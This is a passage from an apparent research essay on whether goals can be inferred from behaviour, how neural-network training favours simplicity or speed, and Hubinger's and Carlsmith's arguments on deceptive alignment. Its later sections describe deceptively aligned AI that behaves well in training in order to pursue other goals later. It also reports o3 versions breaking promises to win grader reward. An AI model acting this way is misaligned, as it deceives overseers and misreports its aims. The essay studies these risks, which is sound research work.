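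All of this depends on the programming language. Armstrong and Mindermann call a language reasonable if the additions are short in it, and they concede that one could invent a language in which a single symbol stands for the sensible pair. The constant may also be large, as a reviewer of an earlier draft objected in the published NeurIPS reviews of *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2018). The number of pairs within c bits of the shortest can grow exponentially with c. The shopper's whole policy takes two bits to write down, so the additions are far longer than the policy they explain. A real person's policy might take billions of bits, and 960 bits would be a negligible share of that.

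### Is the sensible pair longer?

A pair within 960 bits of the shortest can still have far less weight under Solomonoff's method, which halves a program's weight for every extra bit. A pair that is 960 bits shorter than another gets 2⁹⁶⁰ times its weight. If the sensible pair were the shortest by that margin, this form of Occam's razor would favour it over the degenerate pairs. The claim that the razor fails therefore also requires the sensible pair to be longer than the degenerate ones.

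Armstrong and Mindermann call this claim a conjecture and their arguments for it mostly qualitative. They point out that a sensible account of a person has to specify the person's biases in detail. In one experiment, thinking about the last digits of their social security number changed how much people would pay for goods. An exact account would have to include how strong this effect is in each person, and why it seems stronger for chocolate than for wine. They also argue that the choice of account depends on who is judging. Americans and Indians explain the same behaviour differently, and people change their minds about whether a choice was rational when someone argues with them. Finally, they argue that philosophers and economists have long looked for a simple way to derive goals from behaviour and haven't found one. The NeurIPS reviewer first called the assumption behind this step unjustified,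 then raised the paper's score after reading their defence of it.

Despite these arguments, the sensible pair could still be the shortest way to generate the policy. Each degenerate pair contains a program for π, and if the shortest such program is the sensible planner running on the sensible goal, the degenerate pairs are slightly longer than the sensible one. A person's behaviour is complicated and any program for it must be long, so the sensible pair's complexity doesn't count against this possibility. Every program contains more than its output, so the pair can also contain information that the behaviour lacks and still be the shortest.

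The chain rule for description length shows where the disagreement lies. Because a compatible pair determines the policy, its length is

K(p, R) ≈ K(π) + K(p, R | π).

The conjecture is, in effect, that the last term is large for sensible pairs, and the reply is that it may be close to zero.

Armstrong and Mindermann's best argument that the last term is large is based on biases. From the health pair, we can work out how far the shopper falls short of the goal at each decision, which is 0 points at home and 2 at the till. The indifferent and greedy pairs imply no shortfall anywhere, and the anti-greedy pair implies 1 point every time. For a real person, the sensible pair implies a huge and irregular list of shortfalls, so it must contain enough information to produce both the behaviour and the list. Either some short program computes the list from the behaviour, or the sensible pair is much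 longer than the degenerate ones. Nobody has found such a program, but nobody has found the shortest program for a person's behaviour either. If that shortest program consists of a planner and a goal, computing the list from it would take little extra code.

In the maze, the reply is probably right. The shortest program we know uses two lines for the exit and fifteen for the search. The last term is tiny, because nine bits are enough to mark any run of lines in a thirty-line program as "the goal". But marking the wrong lines would also take nine bits, so even here description length helps us find the program but not decide which part of it to call the goal.

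The reply assumes more when it is applied to people. The shortest program that reproduces a person's behaviour may have many parts, none of which is a reward function, and we would still have to decide which parts to respect as goals and which to correct as mistakes.

### Would the same argument rule out physics?

A further objection is that the argument proves too much, because it would also make Occam's razor useless for finding laws of nature. Physicists explain the history of the world, E, by laws L acting on initial conditions C, so that L(C) = E. In a degenerate version of this decomposition, the initial conditions could be empty and the law could state that E happens, or the initial conditions could contain all of E and the law could do nothing. Both versions are at most slightly longer than the shortest pair, as are the degenerate pairs that supposedly make Occam's razor useless for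 finding goals.

One answer is that physicists mostly want to predict events, which corresponds to knowing π, and the theorem assumes the observer already knows π. This is only partly convincing, because physicists also ask what would have happened under other conditions, and the law "E happens" implies that posting nuclear launch codes on the internet would have changed nothing.

A better answer is that physicists see the same laws act on many different initial conditions, because each experiment sets up new ones. Someone watching the shopper sees the planner pursue only one goal, so they are like a physicist who has watched a single experiment and must say which part of the result was due to the apparatus.

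The two cases also differ over double negation. A theory of physics with two cancelling minus signs is clumsy but harmless, because people use the whole theory and the signs cancel. An assistant that infers the shopper's goal takes only the reward function from the pair and maximises it with a better planner. If it picked the negated pair, it would buy chocolate every time. Even if the sensible pair is the shortest, its negation is only a few bits longer, and another language may make the negation shorter.

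### Charging for running time

Armstrong and Mindermann argue in an appendix that using a complexity measure that includes running time does not remove the degenerate pairs. Their version of Kt for pairs adds the lengths of the planner's and the reward function's programs to the logarithm of the time the planner takes on that reward function. Their version of KT uses the time itself instead of its logarithm.

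The argument works for the indifferent pair. A reward of zero takes almost no code and the planner never uses it, so the pair is barely longer or slower than a program for π alone. No compatible pair can score much lower, because they all have to compute π. The argument also works for circuit size if we count the gates that turn a situation into an action, because a reward the planner doesn't use needs no gates.

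The greedy pair is slower. Its planner computes the reward of every available action, and each computation runs the whole policy. In a chess position with 20 legal moves, the policy runs 20 times. This adds only log₂ 20, or 4.3 bits, to Kt, but it multiplies the running time in KT by 20. To avoid this, Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the planner can read the reward function's source code, find the policy in it and run the policy once. They only sketch the proof, and the assumption changes what counts as a planner. But the indifferent pair doesn't need this assumption, and one degenerate pair is enough for the problem to arise.

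Counting computation time as part of complexity can make the problem worse. When each step adds one bit, the short but slow search from the earlier comparison scores about 1.1 trillion, while the heuristics that give the same answers score about 83,000. By this measure, an indifferent planner that runs the heuristics is more than ten million times simpler than a pair that really plans towards its goal, and switching between ordinary programming languages would not reverse that.

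Limiting the length of only one part doesn't help either. The indifferent pair has the shortest possible reward function, and the greedy pair has one of the shortest planners. A rule that the two parts must have similar lengths would exclude both, but a pair that combines them, using the indifferent pair in half of all situations and the greedy pair in the other half, could satisfy it.

### Does looking inside help?

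Some accounts of having a goal depend only on behaviour. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* discusses a behavioural definition by Matt MacDermott and colleagues (2024), on which a decision is goal-directed towards a utility function to the extent that we can predict it well by assuming that it optimises that function. On the mechanistic account in *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Goal-Directedness*, a system has a goal if we can separate its internal workings into a goal and a process that optimises for it. The essay draws the same distinction for honesty, calling someone who tends to tell the truth behaviourally honest and someone who values telling the truth mechanistically honest. It conjectures that behaviourally goal-directed systems will also be mechanistically goal-directed when their goals are complicated and their surroundings varied.

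The greedy pair is a problem for a behavioural account because the goal "do whatever this shopper does" predicts the shopper perfectly, so the account has to limit which goals are allowed. Another problem arises when nothing depends on the agent's choices. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* notes that in a maze without cheese, every route a mouse takes is equally good for getting cheese, so its wandering doesn't show whether it wants any.

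Armstrong and Mindermann give an example of two goals that lead to the same action through different algorithms. Alice is playing poker against Bob and holds a full house, which loses only if Bob has the two remaining tens. She calls. If she wants money, her algorithm may estimate her chance of winning from the cards and call when it is above a half. If she wants to flatter Bob by losing to him, it may estimate the chance from his confident manner and call when it is below a half. Both algorithms call on this hand, and their code shows which goal Alice has only if a variable named "chance of winning" really stands for her chance of winning, but a brain has no variable names. Watching more hands could also separate the two algorithms, because they would act differently when Bob looked nervous.

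Reading a network without labels leads to a similar ambiguity. A common way to test whether a network implements an algorithm is to look for a mapping between their states that still holds when researchers intervene on them. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proves that, under reasonable assumptions, such a mapping exists between any network and any algorithm if the mapping can be arbitrarily complex. The mapping plays the same role as the planner in the theorem that any reward fits any policy. Most researchers allow only linear mappings, which avoids the problem but assumes that networks encode information linearly.

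*Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) counted rival explanations of a network with two hidden layers of three units, trained to output 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. It found 85 parts of the network that each did the whole task alone, and on average 536 consistent ways to read each part as a set of logic gates. Preferring the sparsest part did not single out one explanation. Networks that had to learn several tasks at once had fewer explanations, which suggests that spare capacity causes some of the ambiguity. In pretrained language models, *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) also found that different groups of neurons can each suffice for the same answer. This was common when the model was unsure and less so when it was confident.

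These studies concern how networks compute answers, and many of the rival explanations might still agree about a goal. In a more direct test, reported in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, Rajcic and Søgaard trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two classification tasks. They then trained linear and non-linear classifiers to tell from the raw weights which task each network had learned. Neither kind of classifier did better than chance, and Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that goals are not directly encoded in weights. The task may still have been recoverable from the weights, since running each network on a few examples would probably have revealed it.

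Looking inside a policy helps most when we can also edit what we find. If we edit the line for the exit in the maze program, the agent walks to the new exit. An indifferent planner would have ignored the edit, so we can reject that explanation. Editing the goal shows us the same planner with a different goal, which the observer of the shopper never saw. It doesn't rule out the negated pair, because that pair's reward function would change to match the edit. To rule out that pair, we have to assume that the planner gets things right more often than wrong.

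Finding the line to edit is much harder in a language model. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) had OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B move through grids to a goal square, and trained a separate network to reconstruct the model's map of the grid from its internal activity. On average, 58 per cent of the model's mistaken moves were correct on the reconstructed map, so many of the mistakes may have come from its world model rather than from a different goal. Some matches would occur by chance, since two of the four directions often lead towards the square. The calculation also assumes that the model's goal is to reach the square. When the researchers altered the internal activity, the model's moves changed only if every layer was altered at once, so the researchers could not establish that the model uses the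 reconstructed map.

### What changes when the planner improves

All compatible pairs, by definition, predict the same behaviour in every situation. The theorem therefore doesn't rule out using simplicity to predict behaviour. If developers have seen part of a policy and choose the shortest program that fits, they can describe that program as an indifferent pair or a greedy pair without changing what it does.

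Changing the planner has different effects under different pairs. In the shopper's table, a perfect planner leads to any of the four possible policies, depending on the pair. This matters in practice for AI systems because developers regularly improve planners by training longer or allowing more search. They can expect the improved system to pursue G more effectively only if they know that G was the goal and that the old mistakes came from the planner.

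Arghal and colleagues observed a real case of this. In some grids they placed a key that opened nothing. The model picked it up in 17 per cent of runs, and 75 per cent of its suboptimal moves were towards the key. Perhaps the model's only goal is to reach the square and it moves towards keys because it plans badly, or perhaps collecting keys is also a minor goal. A better planner with the same goals would ignore the keys in the first case and collect them more efficiently in the second.

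Even if we knew an AI's goal and knew that it planned perfectly, we would still be uncertain about its world model. Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, describe a medical AI that always picks whichever of two treatments it expects to work better. In its training environment, treatment A works for 40 per cent of patients and treatment B for 60 per cent. The AI then meets patients whose blood pressure a second drug holds at a fixed level. Under one world model that fits all the training data, A now works for 20 per cent of patients and B for 80 per cent. Under another that fits equally well, A works for 80 per cent and B for 40 per cent. The AI's past behaviour doesn't show which model it has learned, so we can't tell which treatment it will choose. Bellot and colleagues also derive a condition under which past behaviour does rule out some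 choices. The condition is more likely to hold when the new circumstances were common in training.

Observers can narrow the options by adding assumptions. *Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) notes that every method that infers rewards from behaviour alone relies on strong assumptions about how rewards lead to behaviour. It discusses learning this connection from agents whose rewards are known. That works to the extent that the new agent plans like those agents.

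Another approach is to change what a system believes and see how its behaviour changes. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) studied versions of OpenAI's o3 from a training run without safety training, to find out whether the model did what its developers intended or what it believed its grader, the program that scores its outputs, would reward. The two goals lead to the same behaviour whenever the grader rewards what the developers intend, so the researchers trained copies of the model on two sets of invented documents. The first set stated that the grader rewarded finishing tasks while OpenAI's leadership preferred honesty, and the second stated the reverse. A version from late in the run broke an explicit promise in order to finish a task 87 per cent of the time after training on the first set and 9 per cent after the second.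 For an early version, the figures were 40 and 24 per cent.

This is good evidence that the late version followed the grader, provided that the documents changed only the model's beliefs and not its goal or planner. They may have changed more than beliefs, because both sets made the early version break far fewer promises than before. The test also can't show whether a model values the grader's approval for its own sake or as a means to something else, such as avoiding further modification. Models with these two motives would act alike under a grader but could behave very differently once no grader had any power over them.

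## Which kind of simplicity does neural-network training favour?

When several models would behave alike in every test but differently elsewhere, the inductive bias of training determines which one developers get. In experiments with small networks, training has shown a strong bias towards input-output functions with short descriptions. But we can't tell from them whether training favours short programs or small circuits. A large network has a fixed number of layers, which limits how much planning it can do before it answers.

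### Random weights and simple functions

A neural network multiplies its inputs by weights, adds up the results, passes each sum through a simple curve called an activation function, and repeats this in each layer. Training starts from random weights and changes them in small steps that reduce the error on the training data, usually by stochastic gradient descent. Even before training, random weights produce some functions more often than others. For example, if the last layer adds a large enough negative number, the network outputs 0 for every input, whatever its other weights are. A more complicated function requires many weights to have suitable values at once, so fewer random draws produce it.

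Valle Pérez (2018), in *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions*, used a bound from algorithmic information theory to argue that the probability of drawing a function f falls exponentially with its complexity:

P(f) ≲ 2^(−aK̃(f) + b)

Here K̃(f) is a computable stand-in for description length, and a and b are constants. Both small networks and larger image-recognition networks showed the bias. But nobody had weakened the bias to see what happened, so some other property of networks might have explained why they do well on new data.

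Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2025), in *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor*, found a way to weaken networks' bias towards simple functions. Their networks had seven binary inputs, one binary output and ten layers of 40 units. A function from seven bits to one has a 128-bit truth table, so there are 2¹²⁸ (about 3 × 10³⁸) such functions. They measured each function's complexity with a Lempel-Ziv score, which is related to the method behind zip files. The score is based on the number of new patterns that appear from left to right in the truth table, so a repetitive table scores low.

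The networks used the activation function tanh, which maps any number into the range from −1 to 1. Mingard and colleagues drew the random weights from a bell curve and varied its width, σ, from 1 to 8. When the weights are large, small differences between inputs grow from layer to layer, so similar inputs can get unrelated outputs. In 100 million random draws, the bias towards simple functions weakened as σ increased.

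They then trained networks on 64 of the 128 inputs until the networks made no mistakes, and tested them on the other 64. About 1.8 × 10¹⁹ functions fit any 64 answers, and a learner that picks one of these at random does no better than chance on the rest. Networks with σ = 1 did much better than networks with σ = 8 on simple targets, but both did badly on very complex ones. The networks with σ = 1 most often learned a function simpler than the target, while those with σ = 8 typically learned a more complex one. In another test, with 100 training inputs and 10,000 samples, every solution had a complexity below about 70 for σ = 1 and above about 70 for σ = 8.

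At σ = 8, the simplest functions were still about 10²⁵ times as likely as the average function. But the number of functions with complexity K grows roughly as 2^K, and the bias was too weak to offset this. If each function has a probability proportional to 2^(−K), the two factors cancel and every level of complexity is about equally likely in total. The networks with σ = 1 came close to this, which leaves the training data to determine how complex the answer should be. If the probability were proportional to 2^(−0.8K) instead, functions with a complexity of 120 would together be about a million times as likely as those with a complexity of 20. So each simple function can be more likely than each complex one, and the network will still produce complex functions nearly all the time.

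### The bias depends on the network

σ made almost no difference in networks with the ReLU activation function, which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. The bias in these networks stayed about as strong as in tanh networks with σ = 1. When Mingard and colleagues trained tanh networks on 1,000 images of handwritten digits and on 5,000 small photographs, networks with larger initial weights or more layers did worse on new images.

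*Neural Redshift* (2024) argues that random networks favour certain kinds of function, and that the kind depends on the architecture and the activation function. The networks in common use therefore favour simplicity partly because engineers keep the designs that work, and a design that starts with a strong preference for complex functions will work badly on most real data. Mingard and colleagues themselves describe the setting σ = 8 as artificial.

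### From 128 inputs to a large model

Other complexity measures gave similar results in the seven-bit experiments. This makes the finding more robust, but it also means we can't tell from these experiments which measure the bias follows. Every function of seven bits can be computed quickly by a circuit with fewer than 500 gates, which recognises each input that has the less common answer. None of these functions is like the four-kilobyte chess engine, which has a short program but needs a huge circuit. The Lempel-Ziv score also misses some patterns that a short program can generate, and would treat the binary digits of π as random.

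The experiments compare only input-output functions, so they don't show whether a network is more likely to contain a search or a table that gives the same answers. The calculations also cover only networks that make no mistakes on their training data, whereas a language model never predicts text perfectly.

A trained network also need not resemble a random one that fits the data, but an earlier comparison, which Mingard and colleagues cite, found that the two were similar to a first approximation for many datasets and designs. Their own results with seven-bit networks were consistent with this. Evan Hubinger, who was lead author on "Risks from Learned Optimization", discusses this evidence in his talk *How likely is deceptive alignment?* He adds the example of grokking, in which a network trained on arithmetic does poorly on new problems for a long time and then settles on the exact algorithm.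 This suggests that training reaches the same simple solution whichever route it takes. On the other hand, copies of the language model BERT that researchers trained further on the same data sometimes generalised very differently, and reinforcement learning can succeed in one run and fail in the next with identical settings. Hubinger leans slightly towards the view that the route matters little.

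*The Low-Hanging Fruit Prior and sloped valleys in the loss landscape* argues that gradient descent need not end at the simplest solution, because it takes whichever small step reduces the error now. It may miss a planner, for example, because half a search algorithm is of little use, whereas a list of heuristics helps even when it is incomplete.

Mingard and colleagues suspect that much of the recent progress in models such as GPT-4 comes from biases that the training method adds to those already present at random initialisation. Their experiments are good evidence that networks can be strongly biased towards simple functions before training, but only weak evidence about whether a large model will contain a short planner or a long list of heuristics.

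### What a network of fixed depth charges for

Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026), in *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*, estimated how many operations a language model can perform one after another in a single pass. They treat the network as a circuit whose gates handle whole numbers or fractions instead of single bits. Each gate adds, multiplies or compares two numbers, or applies a simple function to one. Adding n numbers takes about log₂ n rounds, because the circuit can add separate pairs at the same time. A network with one input, two layers of four units and one output can perform at most nine operations one after another: two for the first layer, four for the second and three for the output.

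The depth of a function is the depth of the shallowest circuit that computes it, counting only circuits whose size grows at most polynomially with the number of weights. This condition rules out giant lookup tables, which would otherwise count as shallow circuits. Finding the shallowest circuit is usually impractical, so Brown-Cohen and colleagues calculated upper limits on depth. For Google's Gemma 3 models, the limits range from 4,490 operations for the model with one billion weights to 11,662 for the one with 27 billion, at the longest input each accepts. Input length has little effect on these limits. For the largest model, the limit is 11,322 + 20 log₂ T, where T is the number of tokens (words or pieces of words), so doubling the input adds only 20 operations.

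The number of weights and the depth can vary separately. An automatic calculator gave a depth of 4,096 for a model with 91 billion weights that uses about 11 billion of them for each token. The same calculator gave 11,268 for the Gemma 3 model with 12 billion weights. The first model can store far more, but the second can carry out a longer chain of steps. (The calculation for the first model assumed a much shorter input, but by the formula for Gemma this explains only about 130 of the difference.)

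The number of layers limits how many steps a network can take in sequence, and the number of weights limits how much it can store. A network with 28 layers runs all 28 on every input, so a heuristic that needs three layers takes as much computation as a search that needs 25. Hubinger calls the limit on layers a "hard cap" on running time, as opposed to a gradual penalty.

This kind of limit resembles a limit on circuit depth more than anything in Kolmogorov complexity. Like a circuit, a network can't run a loop within a single pass, so in the usual design each repetition needs a new layer with its own weights.

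The earlier circuit for the 5-by-5 maze, for example, works outwards from the exit in 24 rounds and needs 3,840 gates. Each round takes four operations in sequence, so the depth is 96. Another method finds the distances between all pairs of cells by joining pairs of routes into longer ones, which doubles the distance covered in each round, so five rounds are enough. The depth falls to 30, but the number of gates rises to 153,125, about 40 times as many. Both methods are a few lines long as programs. A network with room for only 50 operations in sequence would need the larger circuit, or it could use the smaller one when the exit is within about 12 moves and rely on heuristics when it is further away.

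The comparison with circuits is not exact. A language model applies the same weights to every input token in parallel, so a circuit for it has many more gates than the model has weights. Circuit size also counts every gate, whereas developers fix the number of weights before training begins, so leaving some unused does not make the network smaller. The fixed number only limits how many weights the network can use, and any pressure to use fewer has to come from the bias of training.

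Theory suggests that the depth limit is an obstacle to planning. Brown-Cohen and colleagues report earlier results on transformers, the standard design for language models. A shallow circuit can compute anything that a transformer with a fixed number of layers computes in one pass. Depending on the assumptions, the circuit's depth either stays constant or grows with the logarithm of the input's length. Under widely believed conjectures, circuits of logarithmic depth can't solve some problems that are solvable in polynomial time, including finding the best policy in a Markov decision process, the standard mathematical form of a reinforcement learning problem. These results concern inputs that grow without limit, so they don't show how many moves ahead a particular model can plan.

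### How reasoning in text changes the balance

A language model can get around the depth limit by writing text before it answers. It produces one token in each pass, and that token becomes part of the input for the next pass, so the last layer's result can feed back into the first layer. If the largest Gemma 3 model writes 1,000 tokens, the limit on the longest chain of operations rises from 11,662 to nearly 11.7 million, without any extra weights.

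This lets the network run a loop. In the maze, it could complete ten rounds, write down the distances it has found and continue in the next pass. It needs weights only for those ten rounds and for reading and writing the distances, however many rounds the maze takes. The number of weights a planner needs then behaves more like program length than circuit size, as in a recurrent network.

"Risks from Learned Optimization" argued that a penalty on description length favours search and a penalty on running time favours stored heuristics, which save time but use up weights. Reasoning in text gives a model more time without adding weights, so by this argument it should shift the balance towards search.

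However, each token of text carries at most about 17 bits when the vocabulary has 151,936 tokens, as in Brown-Cohen and colleagues' model with 91 billion weights. Later passes can also read what lower layers computed for earlier tokens, but only the text carries information from the top of the network back to the bottom. A planner that has to keep track of thousands of possibilities would need to write a lot of text.

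Other designs widen the channel or avoid it. In a recurrent network, information passes from each token to the next within a layer, so the longest chain of operations grows with the length of the input. Some experimental models feed the numbers from the last layer back into the first without choosing a token. *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth* (2026) discusses these designs and models that reason in "abstract" tokens, which do not correspond to ordinary language.

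Text diffusion models draft many tokens at once and revise them repeatedly. *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (2026) calculates an upper limit of 608,016 operations for one such model, DiffusionGemma, with 48 revisions. The corresponding ordinary model, Gemma 4 26B A4B, has a limit of 21,235 for a single pass. DiffusionGemma usually stops after 12 to 16 revisions, so its usual limit may be about a third of the 48-revision figure.

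A model with more steps available may not use them to plan. It still needs learned heuristics to choose which possibilities to write about, and a long text may contain very little search. Every token also costs money and delays the answer, so running time matters in a way that it doesn't within a single pass. If developers reward brevity, training should favour planning only on inputs where it helps enough to justify the extra length. Hubinger suggests that reasoning in text may create a bias towards a low average running time, since each input gets the shortest text that solves it.

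### Does training penalise extra computation?

Much discussion of this question concerns deceptive alignment, in which a system behaves well during training only because this helps it pursue a different goal later. Such a system could have a very simple goal, but it needs extra reasoning to work out that good behaviour serves that goal. Training that penalises computation should therefore favour a system that pursues the intended goal directly. The same trade-off arises for any agent that can either store a conclusion or derive it each time.

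Hubinger thinks a strong bias towards speed would be uncompetitive, because the resulting systems would perform badly on new data. His main evidence is a pattern called double descent. As researchers enlarge a network, its error on new data falls, then rises to a peak at about the size where the network can just fit its training data, and then falls again. Hubinger treats the smallest network that fits the data as the fastest, and that network lies at the peak.

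Hubinger's *Musings on the Speed Prior*, which argues both sides, gives the example of a learner that watches balls bouncing in a box. In the training data, each ball hits only its near neighbours. The simplest program checks every pair of balls for collisions. A faster one checks only neighbours, but fails as soon as the balls mix. The essay's best argument on the other side is the human brain, which copes well with new problems even though it has a huge memory, performs each step slowly and so must rely heavily on stored results.

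Double descent is weaker evidence than it first appears. A reader commenting on the essay objects that these experiments vary the width of the layers, not their number, so the number of steps in sequence barely changes. Hubinger notes in the essay that networks with very different ratios of width to depth perform about equally well, which suggests that developers could penalise depth heavily with little loss of performance. Carlsmith reports Rohin Shah's point that current models don't fit their training data. A network with few weights is both fast and short to write down, so if the peak is evidence against favouring speed, it is equally evidence against favouring a small number of weights.

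The April 2022 post *The Speed + Simplicity Prior is probably anti-deceptive* argues that training already has a moderate bias towards speed. Developers have a limited budget, so doubling the computation in each training episode halves the number of episodes they can run. The post compares an honest agent, which stores a good approximation of what training rewards, with a deceptive agent, which stores a very simple goal and works out in every episode what training rewards. The deceptive agent has a shorter program but takes longer to run. The author expects training to favour the honest agent under most reasonable weightings of program length against running time, because an agent that searches for a fact also has to consider many wrong candidates.

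Whether that is right depends on how the measure counts time. An agent may have to try 2¹⁰⁰ candidates to find a 100-bit fact by blind search. This adds about 100 bits to Kt, the same as storing the fact, if we ignore the code that recognises the right answer. With any clue that narrows the search, finding the fact again adds fewer bits than storing it. If the measure instead adds one bit per step, even a search through a thousand candidates adds more bits than storage. Neither rule applies within a single pass of a network, where a search adds nothing for time if it fits into the available layers and is impossible if it doesn't.

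The post also proposes that developers strengthen the bias by starting with few steps for each action and adding more only until the system performs well. The author warns that this may not work if the system keeps memories between episodes, because it could then do the reasoning once and reuse the result.

Carlsmith's best guess is that the disadvantage of a deceptive system's extra reasoning outweighs the advantage of its simpler goal, but he thinks both effects could easily be too small to matter. He imagines a network with 1,000 layers that performs fewer than 10,000 steps in sequence, and supposes that the extra reasoning takes at least ten of them. That is about 0.1 per cent of the computation, a much larger share than the fraction of weights he thinks a simpler goal would save. He notes that differences of this size might still matter less than how much space the model has for written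 reasoning or how early the developers stop training.

The reasoning may take more than ten steps. In the example with 91 billion weights, each of the 28 layers takes about 146 operations in sequence, so ten operations are less than a tenth of one layer. If the reasoning took three layers, it would use 11 per cent of the depth. But as Carlsmith points out, some of it could run in parallel with useful work, and if the task doesn't need every layer, the reasoning could use the spare ones without taking any away from the task. In a single pass, the reasoning could therefore reduce the depth available for the task by anything from zero to a substantial share.

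In models that reason in text, the extra reasoning might be a short passage at the beginning. *Thinking about reasoning models made me less worried about scheming* considers DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which learned to reason in text through reinforcement learning. It predicts that if a model of this kind started out with such a passage, training would not remove it, even with a mild penalty on length, because training explores too few alternatives and tolerates too much waste. The prediction is a guess, as are most of the numbers in the debate, but researchers could measure how training trades storage against computation in existing models.

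### Measuring description length in trained networks

Urdshals, Lau and colleagues (2025), in *Compressibility Measures Complexity*, estimated how much information the weights of a trained network hold. One measure of this is how precisely the weights must be specified for the network to keep working almost as well. This is better than counting the weights, because many of them may have little effect.

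Suppose a network has two weights, w₁ and w₂, and its loss, the measure of error that training reduces, is w₁² + w₂². The settings with a loss below ε form a disc of area πε. Halving ε halves the area, so specifying a point inside the disc takes one more bit. If the loss is instead w₁², the second weight has no effect, and the settings with a loss below ε form a strip whose area is proportional to √ε. Halving ε then adds only half a bit. In general, the volume of settings with a loss below ε shrinks roughly as ε^λ, where λ, the learning coefficient, is 1 for the disc and ½ for the strip.

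The coefficient λ comes from singular learning theory, which studies models in which many settings of the weights compute the same function. Urdshals and colleagues proved that λ also determines a description length. Suppose someone sends n independent observations to a person who knows the network's design but not its weights. The sender can first describe the weights and then use the network to compress the data. If some setting of the weights matches the true source exactly, the message need only be about λ log n longer than the best possible one. When every weight matters independently, λ is half the number of weights, but in a neural network it can be much smaller.

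Solutions with a low λ take up more of the space of possible weights when the tolerance is small, so random draws are more likely to land on them. This helps explain why a random network that fits its data tends to be simple, but it doesn't show that gradient descent finds the solution with the lowest λ.

Urdshals and colleagues tested the theory on the Pythia language models, with up to 6.9 billion weights, at many points during training. They rounded the weights to fewer and fewer possible values until the loss had risen by 0.5. Models with a higher estimated λ reached that limit with less rounding. The relation was close to a straight line over a large part of training (R² of 0.98), though the fit left out some points in training. The estimates rose as training continued, so the models became harder to compress as they learned. Training therefore does not keep description length low in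 absolute terms. At most, it reaches each level of performance with few bits, but this experiment did not test that.

The estimates also depend on the procedure's settings and probably differ from the true values, which nobody knows for large transformers. A rise of 0.5 in the loss is large, because the probability the model gives to the correct next token typically falls by about 40 per cent. Rounding could destroy information the model needs only in rare situations while raising the average loss by much less than 0.5, so this test is barely sensitive to such information.

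λ is closest to one of the earlier measures, the conditional description length of the weights given the network's design. It does not account for running time, and it is a single number for the whole network, so it can't show how much of the information belongs to the world model, the heuristics or a goal.

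## How much does goal length matter when rival policies share a world model?

We may be able to compare two networks without knowing how many bits each one's goal takes up. If both contain the same world model and planner, those parts cancel out and only the goals differ. The difference may be a few dozen bits out of billions. Whether a difference this small affects which network training produces depends on how the bias towards simplicity works and on whether the other parts are in fact the same.

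### Hubinger's sum

In *How likely is deceptive alignment?*, Hubinger compares three kinds of system that would all behave perfectly during training. An internally aligned system has the developers' objective built in. A corrigibly aligned system has a rule for finding out what the developers want, and then does that. The last is the deceptively aligned system discussed earlier. Hubinger approximates the complexity of each as

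C(system) ≈ C(world model) + C(optimisation procedure) + C(objective)

where the optimisation procedure is the planner. All three systems need a good world model, because they couldn't do well without understanding their surroundings, and a planner that can handle many tasks. Hubinger therefore treats these two terms as equal and compares only the shortest objective of each kind.

The internally aligned system has to contain the whole training objective. The corrigibly aligned one needs only the shortest rule that always leads to that objective. The deceptive one can have any long-term objective, such as collecting gold coins, so its objective stays the same length however complicated the developers' wishes are. Hubinger concludes that the deceptive system is the simplest of the three if those wishes are complicated enough. Hubinger doesn't expect that real systems will necessarily look like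 this sum, but thinks the conclusions will carry over to them.

The sum resembles the earlier upper bound on a single policy's description length, but upper bounds don't determine which of two policies is shorter. If one policy takes at most 7,200 bits and another at most 7,300, the second may still be shorter. Hubinger's comparison works only if the sum is nearly exact for every system.

By the chain rule, the description length of all three parts together is about

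K(world model, planner) + K(goal | world model, planner).

The first term is the same for all the rivals, so they differ only in the conditional description length of their goals. A goal that would be long to write from scratch can be short by this measure. For a maze agent that sees only photographs, a way of recognising exits might take millions of bits to describe, but if its world model already contains one, the goal needs only a few bits to refer to it.

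The chain rule is only approximate, and for a world model of a billion bits its error can be around 30 bits, as large as the differences between short goals. The error shrinks to a constant if we condition on the shortest program for the shared parts, but that constant depends on the programming language, which matters a great deal when the goals are short. In a trained network, the relevant language is presumably the network's own way of storing and using concepts, which nobody chose or can read well enough to measure a goal's length in it.

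### Pointing at a concept

Hubinger calls such a reference a pointer. Suppose an agent learns to collect gold coins in a video game. Early in training, it has a crude coin detector that feeds directly into its choice of action. It also learns a more accurate concept of a coin, because it needs one to plan. Training can then improve the agent's performance by letting the accurate concept, rather than the detector, guide its actions. The agent's weights already store the concept, so training only has to connect it to the part that selects actions.

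A short pointer can pick out the wrong thing. Hubinger's example is a duckling that follows whatever it sees first after hatching. This rule for finding its mother is very short, but it fails if a human raises the duckling. Similarly, the pointers "what this person says", "what the person in that chair says" and "what the head of the company says" may all lead to the same behaviour for a long time. Hubinger thinks training would need many steps to find a pointer that works in every case. The length of a pointer therefore depends on how many similar but wrong targets it has to exclude, and on whether the world model already has a single concept for the right target or only the pieces to build one.

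A model probably already has the concepts that many goals require. *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* notes that current models first learn from a vast amount of human text, so they need to understand ideas such as honesty and helpfulness early. A deceptive system would also need these concepts, because it has to know what its developers want in order to imitate it, so it can't save any weights by leaving them out.

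Carlsmith asks why it should take more weights to point at a complicated concept than at a simple one. Pleasure may be a simpler concept than *wabi-sabi*, the Japanese appreciation of imperfect and impermanent beauty. But once a network has both concepts, the instruction "go for that" could be the same length for either.

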